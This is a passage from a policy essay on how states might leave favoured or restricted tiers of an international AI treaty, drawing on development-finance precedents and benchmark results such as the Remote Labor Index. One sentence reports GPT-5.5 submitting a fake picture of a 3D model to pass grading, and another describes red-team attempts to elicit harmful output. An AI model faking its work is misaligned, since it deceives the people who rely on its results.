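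| | Favoured tier | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| What leaving brings | A loss | A gain |
| Tempting false report | "We are still weak" | "We are already safe" |
| Who may resist the exit | The state itself | Rivals already outside the tier |
| Main cost of leaving too early | Hardship for the state that leaves | Danger to other states |

The development record applies directly only to exits from favoured tiers. Its closest parallel to leaving a restricted tier is joining the EU's GSP+ scheme, since countries want to join and must qualify. If the EU doubts that a GSP+ country is complying, the country must prove that it is. A treaty could likewise require a state that says its AI is safe to prove it.

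Arms control is closer in subject, but most of its examples are of states leaving before a treaty had achieved its purpose. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, which many members still do not recognise.

### Aid or exchange?

Whether a treaty can end a benefit depends partly on what it shares. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe sharing resources, access or profits. A treaty can stop profit payments or close an account, but it cannot reliably take back a copy of a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers sharing a model that a group of allied states had trained together, either by giving users access through a central service or by giving governments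 the weights. Graduation could end access to the service, but a government that already had the weights would lose only future updates.

The right exit test also depends on why the members share AI's benefits. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists economic growth and technological self-determination among the motives. If the aim is growth, a state could leave once its economy was doing well, even if all its models came from abroad. If the aim is self-determination, it would need to stay until it could run its own systems.

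Some benefits would be offered in exchange for something, not as aid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that many international agreements look more like deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which can be seen as sharing benefits with poorer countries in exchange for their genetic resources. An AI treaty might similarly offer computing power to states that agree not to train dangerous models.

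Graduation fits badly with a deal of this kind. As a state becomes more capable, it needs the computing power less, but its promise of restraint becomes more valuable to everyone else. Ending the benefit at that point would remove the state's reason to keep the promise. GSP+ already has a version of this problem. The Philippines could carry out all 32 required conventions and still lose its zero duties because its income rose. In an exchange, the benefit should probably last as long as the restraint does.

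### Formula or discretion?

The record supports using a published formula to start the exit from a favoured tier. The EU's formula gives exporters years of warning. When the United States used discretion, the reasons for a removal were hard to separate, and IDA's discretion has let some countries stay for decades.

A capability formula would be harder to publish in full. Anyone can check income figures without making them less useful, but developers can train a model on a published test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Remote Labor Index*, a test built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. They made ten projects public and kept 230 private. Under a treaty with a similar test, governments could know the threshold but could not predict their exact scores.

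Someone also has to judge the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists were often inadequate, because work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Human graders instead decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and they agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. This suggests that graders can be consistent when the question is narrow, although those working for rival governments might agree less often.

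Advance notice of an exit is riskier in a tier that restricts its members than in one that gives them benefits. A garment exporter can use a known exit date to prepare for higher duties. Finke points out that an AI developer that knows when a training limit will expire can prepare to train a much larger model the next day. Discretion over timing is therefore easier to justify for relaxing a limit than for ending a benefit.

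How much discretion governments would accept depends on how worried they are. Finke would put accuracy ahead of national freedom and easy verification, but assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably insist on a condition they could check themselves.

### One measure or several?

A single capability index could be misleading in an AI treaty, much as income per head can be in development lending. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on Epoch's own capability index.

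A better approach for a favoured tier might be to adapt IDA's two tests, which cover income and access to other finance. Eligibility could depend on whether a state's own capability is low and whether it can buy or rent what it needs on reasonable terms. A poor state with good engineers but no affordable supplier would then qualify for help. A rich state with no AI industry would not qualify if it had several reliable suppliers.

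Reliability matters because access to a foreign model can end suddenly. Government directives forced Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). US export controls interrupted an evaluation of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. If a treaty counted rented models as a state's own capability, it could withdraw help just before the state lost access to them.

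The UN lets a country leave the LDC list after passing two of three tests. That rule is tolerable for a favoured tier because the remaining weakness mainly hurts the country itself. In a restricted tier it could hurt others, since a state might protect its models well against theft and still be unable to stop people from misusing them.

Suppose an unsafe state has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of three independent safety tests by luck. It would have about a 10 per cent chance of passing at least two, but less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all three. A safe state with a 90 per cent chance on each test would pass at least two 97 per cent of the time, but all three only 73 per cent of the time. Requiring all three would hold back some safe states, which seems acceptable if the danger is severe and those states can soon try again.

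### How long above the line?

A country needs at least six and a half years to leave the LDC list after it first passes the test, and Bangladesh will have taken eleven years if it leaves in 2029. AI can change a great deal in that time. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of projects on which an AI agent does at least as well as the human professional who originally did the work.

| Date | Best score | System |
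|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose more than sixteenfold in little over a year, and a body that held reviews every three years, as the CDP does, could have missed the whole rise. A state that first passed a treaty's test in October 2025 and left at the UN's fastest pace would still be in its tier in early 2032.

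The comparison has limits. Better models explain only part of the increase. In the July tests, a second AI checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for other models. In addition, the index measures the best system in the world, not the capability of any one state, which may progress slowly or improve overnight by buying access to a better model.

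Even so, an AI treaty would need to measure capability at least once a year, and probably more often for the leading states. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a gap that short, China could be well behind the American frontier at one annual review and reach that same level, undetected, before the next.

Waiting several years before acting on a result is also less necessary in an AI treaty. The EU's three-year count protects countries from losing preferences after a brief boom. A trained model's abilities do not rise and fall with the economy, so the main risk is a bad measurement. Having two teams test a few months apart could guard against that.

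The teams would need human graders. When the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tried automated graders, they overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, 新智元 reported. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

A longer trial makes more sense for a restricted tier, because safety can fail under pressure that a short test does not apply. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

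The threshold may also need to move. IDA's cut-off has fallen far behind world income. If an AI treaty fixed its threshold at the level of today's best models and frontier capability doubled every year, a state that reached the threshold three years later would have an eighth of the capability of the best models at that time, and might still need help.

A favoured tier could avoid this by setting its threshold as a share of the frontier, although some states might then never reach it. A relative threshold would be a mistake in a restricted tier, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer when stronger models exist.

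### Sudden or gradual loss?

Suppose a treaty gives a state computing power worth $500 million a year until the state scores 100 on a capability index. The state has just reached 100. The treaty either ends the benefit at once or cuts it by $100 million a year, so that it reaches zero in the fifth year. The government can report the true score from the start, or report 99 in the first year and the true score afterwards.

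| Benefit received ($ million) | Sudden end, true report | Sudden end, reports 99 | Taper, true report | Taper, reports 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Year 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The false report gains the state $500 million under both rules. A taper softens the loss for an honest state, but it does not reduce the total reward for cheating, because the false report delays the whole schedule by a year.

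The taper does spread out the reward. By the end of the first year, the government has gained the full $500 million under a sudden end, but only $100 million under the taper. Inspectors who discovered the true score at that point could put the state back on the honest schedule and keep it from gaining the other $400 million.

Reducing the benefit gradually as the score rises would shrink the reward for underreporting much more. The treaty could pay the full amount up to a score of 90, then take away $25 million for each additional point until the benefit reached zero at 110. A state with a score of 100 would receive $250 million a year and would gain only $25 million by reporting 99.

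Cheating is easier to deter when the gain is smaller. Suppose a state caught cheating must return the gain and pay a fine of $100 million. Understating its score by one point is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 83 per cent if the benefit ends suddenly, or above 20 per cent if the benefit is linked to the score. A government could still gain more from a score-linked benefit by understating its score by ten points, but inspectors would be more likely to notice.

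The same arithmetic applies to real progress. If benefits end suddenly at 100, a government does better to stay at 99 unless the improvement is worth more than $500 million a year to the state. Exporters seem to have responded to a similar threat under the EU's product graduation rule.

Five years may be too long for an AI taper. A taper of that length would cost $1 billion for each state that left, enough to support another state in full for two years. A better guide to its length is the time a state would need to replace the computing power it was losing. Finke reports that the fastest planned gigawatt frontier data centre would take twelve months to build. Poorer states with weak electricity grids would need longer, so two or three years seems a reasonable guess.

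### A middle tier

GSP+ and IDA's blend category both provide a stage between full support and none. An AI treaty could do the same by letting a state that had left the favoured tier buy computing power at half price if it met security standards. The discount would give the state a reason to protect its chips and models.

IDA's gap category shows how an intermediate stage can become permanent if countries choose when to be assessed. An AI treaty could instead require assessments of every middle-tier state on a fixed schedule.

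In a restricted tier, intermediate stages would let members see the effects of each increase before allowing the next. Finke envisages raising the limit on training compute gradually. Raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, for example, could take four steps of roughly 3.2 times each, with testing after every step. Better algorithms would make capabilities rise at each step by more than the added compute alone would produce.

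### A way back

Leaving a favoured tier early is less risky if a state can easily return, but IDA has usually readmitted countries only after a crisis had destroyed their creditworthiness. A state that depended on a foreign AI supplier could lose access in a day, so a treaty would need to restore help within weeks. IDA's occasional temporary lending to countries that have left is a better model for this than full reverse graduation.

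Reversing a graduation from a restricted tier means reimposing a limit, which may come too late. A treaty could require a developer to shut down a model, but it could not recover copies that thieves or the developer itself had already released. IDA can tolerate the return of about a quarter of its graduates, but a treaty that had to reimpose its limits on dangerous AI that often would be far harder to defend.

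### Who decides?

The UN record suggests that an AI treaty should give experts a narrow question and make their answer hard to ignore. Governments accepted the CDP's finding that Bangladesh met the criteria but set aside its advice on the length of the extension.

Finke suggests a similar role for experts in a restricted tier. Governments could agree in advance on a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and an expert council would judge whether anyone had solved them. One candidate is building a capable AI system whose outputs researchers can fully explain by the concepts it uses internally. Experts might disagree less about whether someone had done that than about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, although solving one problem would not make all AI safe.

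The treaty would also need a default for when governments disagreed. A rule like the EU's, under which a removal takes effect unless lawmakers block it in time, would suit a favoured tier because delay could not keep a state there. In a restricted tier, it would be safer to keep the limit until members agreed to relax it.

That default would give a lot of power to whoever could withhold agreement. Scher and colleagues defend their two-country council partly by arguing that an agreement with fewer parties can respond more quickly. The argument for speed is strong, given how fast AI has improved, but it applies more to imposing limits than to lifting them. One compromise would let a small council tighten limits quickly but give a wider group of members the power to relax them.

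### Where the comparison breaks down

IDA lends to governments, which sign the loan agreements and publish national accounts, but AI capability often belongs to companies. A government may not know what a company in its territory can do, and the company may move its work abroad. A treaty would therefore need to require reports from companies as well as governments.

Companies also have their own reasons to disclose or hide information. Anthropic published Fable's score partly to attract customers, and such advertising would make it harder for a government to pretend that its AI industry was weak. In a restricted tier, the same commercial pressure would encourage companies to overstate their models' safety.

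Capability also spreads in ways that income does not. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model with published weights, and a research team can rent computing power in another country. A state could therefore cross a treaty's threshold without building anything an inspector could see. A limit on only some states would also be weak if their researchers could rent computing power elsewhere.

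Staying in a tier too long could do a different kind of harm under an AI treaty than in development finance. When Guyana keeps its access to IDA after becoming rich, poorer countries may receive fewer cheap loans. A state that kept subsidised computing power after learning to build dangerous models could use it to build them. A treaty would need separate authority to suspend that computing power immediately on security grounds, even if the state's support was due to taper off slowly. The state could still receive safer help, such as money or access to medical software.

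The deepest difference from development aid is that the case for a safety limit usually becomes stronger as a state gets better at building AI. An income threshold can end aid because the case for aid weakens as a country becomes richer. A state could therefore grow out of a favoured tier but not out of a restricted one. To justify its release from a restricted tier, someone would have to show that the danger had fallen, and much of that evidence might have to come from research outside the state.
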